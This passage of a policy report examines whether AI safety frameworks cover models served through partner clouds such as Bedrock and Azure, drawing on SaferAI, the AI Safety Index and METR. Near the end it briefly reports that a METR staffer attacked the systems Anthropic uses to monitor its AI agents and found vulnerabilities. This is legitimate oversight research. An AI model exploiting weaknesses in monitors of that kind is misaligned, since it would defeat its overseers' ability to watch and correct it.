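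OpenAI's statement doesn't name the cloud that will host the models. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported that OpenAI wasn't yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses. OpenAI's models have since gone on sale on Amazon's Bedrock. On paper, OpenAI has more control over safeguards in this classified deployment than on Azure's commercial service, where Microsoft runs the model and the filters. The agreement doesn't appear to cover models that the Pentagon buys from Microsoft under Microsoft's terms. If it doesn't, the military could still get an OpenAI model without OpenAI's red lines, as it did in 2023.

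### Who should decide what is allowed

The first argument for leaving these decisions to the government is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither has much power over Anthropic's chief executive. The appeals court likewise held that weighing the competing risks was a job for the President and the defense secretary. The law already limits surveillance and the use of force, and a private company that adds its own limits is in effect making military policy.

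*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, adds a practical argument that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty". As an example, Michael said that during the negotiations Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. A commander under attack couldn't sensibly wait for the company's response.

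Anthropic replied that it accepted the Pentagon's authority over military decisions and had never objected to any particular operation. In its view, it was declining to sell its product for two uses, one of which the product couldn't yet perform safely. A supplier can refuse to certify its product for a particular use without taking control of military decisions.

OpenAI accepted more of the government's argument than Anthropic did. It said that AI companies had to work closely with the democratic process, and it tied most of its contractual limits to existing law. But it kept its own red lines and safeguards, and it told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply chain risk. The two companies disagreed mainly about how to write and enforce the limits.

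The argument from democracy is a strong reason to let the government choose its own suppliers, and nobody in the case disputed its right to do that. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. The argument is a much weaker reason to punish a company for refusing, because an elected government that can buy from OpenAI, Google or xAI doesn't need Anthropic's consent to carry out its policy. It would be stronger if only one developer had a model good enough for the job.

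Amodei's point about surveillance is harder for the government to answer. If the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do, "all lawful uses" may include uses that voters and legislators never considered. Congress could address this by legislating on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Unlike any developer's usage policy so far, a statute would bind the Pentagon whether it bought a model from Anthropic, from Palantir or through Azure.

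## How outside reviewers have judged the frameworks' coverage of clouds

Several outside groups have compared or graded AI companies' safety frameworks, but the two main scorecards have no criterion for models served through another company's cloud. Anthropic ranked first and OpenAI second in both, but neither ranking is evidence of how well the companies' safeguards work on Bedrock or Azure.

### SaferAI's study of 12 frameworks

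The most detailed review comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored 12 companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company looks for, and how it thinks they could lead to harm.
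- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it accepts, and which test results call for stronger safeguards.
- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards themselves, and the checks that they keep working.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object and who audits.

A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher initially scored three areas and a second scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. For each of the 780 scores, the team gave its reasons, any relevant quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

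OpenAI scored 33%, just behind Anthropic's 34%. Amazon and Microsoft both scored the median of 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. None of the 65 criteria covers hosts, resellers or partner clouds, so the company could have reached that score without mentioning a host.

SaferAI suggests that companies building on other developers' models could use its scores to understand risks they might inherit. But a hospital that uses Claude through Bedrock, for example, can't tell from Anthropic's score of 34% whether Anthropic's safeguards apply on Bedrock.

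### How a framework can score well and leave out clouds

Criterion 3.1.2.1 is the most relevant to clouds. It covers whether the company has precisely defined its deployment measures, meaning its safeguards against misuse, for every level of protection that its models might need. A developer can earn a high score by naming the classifier it will run at each level, describing its refusal training and setting rules for vetting users. It would lose no points for leaving out who runs the classifier on a partner's cloud, or whether anyone does.

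SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which still had the clause on third-party environments. In its note on this criterion, SaferAI quotes the clause's heading but doesn't discuss the clause. It gave Anthropic 50% because Anthropic described its ASL-2 measures in detail and its ASL-3 measures mostly as outcomes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also got 50%, though neither has a comparable clause in its current framework. Anthropic apparently got no credit here for the clause, its only explicit requirement about partners' systems.

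The criterion also has little effect on the total score. It makes up 60% of the score for deployment measures, which are 35% of one half of risk treatment, so it is about 2.6% of the total score. If SaferAI had cut Anthropic's score on the criterion from 50% to zero for leaving clouds undefined, Anthropic's total would have dropped by 1.3 percentage points, to roughly the same as OpenAI's.

Three other criteria leave similar gaps:

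- **Pausing and withdrawal.** SaferAI asks companies to describe their processes for de-deployment, as part of a wider criterion on pausing. Anthropic got 50% for that criterion and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort. OpenAI also got 50%, although SaferAI notes that it didn't address withdrawal. Neither company had to explain how it would get a host to remove a model.
- **Sharing information.** Amazon got 75%, partly for its plans to share information about threats with other AI companies, though these wouldn't oblige AWS to warn Anthropic about misuse on Bedrock.
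- **Security of the weights.** Amazon had the highest score of all for its security measures, 74%, after describing them over nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. But the score is for protecting Amazon's own models, not Claude.

A criterion for clouds wouldn't be hard to write. On SaferAI's scale, version 2.2 of the RSP might score 50%, since it required Anthropic to address partners' systems but not to publish the full results. OpenAI might score 10% for its promise to consider a model's "release and distribution strategy". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, which has no specific provision on partners, might score zero. To score close to 100%, a developer would have to promise to publish which safeguards run on each host and let an outsider check them.

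### What the study made of Anthropic's revisions

SaferAI came close to addressing whether the commitments cover cloud hosts' staff when it marked Anthropic down for changing its rule on insiders in May 2025. Oliver Habryka's argument that cloud companies could take Claude's weights relied partly on the same change. But SaferAI's summary wrongly describes "sophisticated insiders" as people the security measures had to resist, when Anthropic's footnote put them out of scope. SaferAI also criticises Anthropic for not justifying the change, although Anthropic gave a short justification in its changelog.

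Version 3.0 of the RSP came out after the assessment period, but SaferAI mentions it as an example of a change that a company explained at length. The praise is for Anthropic's explanation of its decision to give up its promise to pause unilaterally. The study doesn't mention that the same version dropped the criterion on third-party environments.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, from safety benchmarks to whistleblowing policies. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The experts could choose how to weight the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic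 got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

None of the 37 indicators is about hosts or clouds. For its section on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though the institute's own experts did the grading. The two reviews therefore aren't fully independent, and a subject missing from SaferAI's criteria could easily be missing from the Index too.

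The Index also doesn't grade Amazon or Microsoft. It does include Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, but for the models they develop. Nobody has graded Amazon on how it handles Claude, or Google on how it handles another developer's model.

Anthropic's grade was C+ in both the winter and summer editions, although the company dropped its third-party criterion between them. The experts did object to other parts of the RSP's revision. They mainly recommended that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing, set numerical risk thresholds, put as much effort into preventing harm as into detecting it, and strengthen its safeguards for military use.

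The recommendation on military use is indirectly relevant to clouds. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about Claude's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision. His answer is consistent with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. To strengthen safeguards on the systems the Pentagon uses, Anthropic would need the agreement of the Pentagon and the companies that run them.

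The institute could easily add a question about which safeguards run on which clouds to the survey it sends each company, and a refusal to answer would also be informative. This year's survey had 35 questions, mostly about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices. Five of the nine companies replied, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### METR's comparison

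METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what 12 companies' policies have in common, such as plans for oversight and for updating the policy, but doesn't score them. It also notes some differences, for example that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

METR's comparison is organised around common elements. This is a good way to find out what has become normal in the industry, but it can easily miss a clause that only one company has. Anthropic's clause on third-party environments may have been one of these. METR last updated the comparison in December 2025, two months before Anthropic removed that clause.

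### Where the rankings agree and differ

The table includes the main developers and hosts. "Deployment measures" is the part of SaferAI's score most relevant to misuse on a cloud.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, deployment measures | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 40% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 40% | C | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | D+ | C- |
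| Google DeepMind | 20% | 40% | C | C |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 19% | F | D |

Both reviews found that companies often set vague risk thresholds, lack independent audits and leave it unclear who has the final say, and that some companies had weakened earlier promises. These faults matter on every platform. If a developer hasn't defined an acceptable level of risk for its own service, nobody can check whether a host meets it.

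The reviewers disagree most clearly over Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead because Meta described its threat scenarios and its monitoring after release more explicitly, while Google used more discretionary wording. The Index puts Google well ahead, as does AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, which gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI attributes the difference to its scoring only the text of the framework, whereas the other two also count things such as safety research and reports on individual models.

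None of these reasons concerns clouds. If SaferAI had included a cloud criterion, Google might well have moved back ahead of Meta in its ranking, because Google clearly defines external deployment.

### Who has raised the question

Press coverage of the scorecards has mostly reported their general findings. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered an earlier release of SaferAI's ratings, and Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the weakened promises described in the latest Index.

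People outside the formal reviews have addressed clouds more directly, usually because of a particular case. Habryka asked about the security of weights in partners' data centres, Bedrock customers and security researchers complained about data retention, and Wired asked whether OpenAI's ban on military use had applied on Azure.

Anthropic said its ASL-3 protections applied on every cloud, while OpenAI and Microsoft said OpenAI's policies had never applied on Azure. These answers aren't directly comparable, because the first was about safeguards and the second about usage rules. Still, a reviewer who asked Anthropic and OpenAI the same question might find a larger difference between them than the one point separating them in SaferAI's ranking.

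### What grading documents can't show

A framework's score measures what the company has written. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that even the broader Index doesn't certify how safely a model performs in production.

SaferAI acknowledges that a company may do more or less than it promises. It cites xAI, which promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Similarly, nobody could have learned from version 2.2 of the RSP that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers weren't running on contractors' chats. A classifier missing from a cloud host's machines would be just as hard to discover by reading the policy.

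Grading only the framework can also leave out evidence in a developer's favour. In its 2025 report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic claimed that its classifiers were consistent across environments. SaferAI excluded such reports, partly because they may describe only what a company did at one time and because large companies publish more of them. That is fair for a study of promises, but it means Anthropic's most specific public statement about safeguards on clouds couldn't affect its score.

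SaferAI graded Anthropic's RSP rather than its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, because the RSP was more comprehensive. The 34% score therefore applies to Anthropic's voluntary policy and not to the framework, which California is more likely to enforce.

The Index uses more kinds of evidence, but the Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It doesn't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this. For a model on Bedrock, a reviewer would also need to see the contract between Anthropic and AWS and the records of what ran on AWS's machines.

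Outside reviewers can sometimes examine a company's internal systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also published its approach to protecting confidential information, so secrecy needn't rule out this kind of work.

A similar test of Claude's safeguards on Bedrock would need AWS's permission as well as Anthropic's. The reviewers would also need to be free to publish their findings. SaferAI checked whether companies promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, and all 12 scored 0%.
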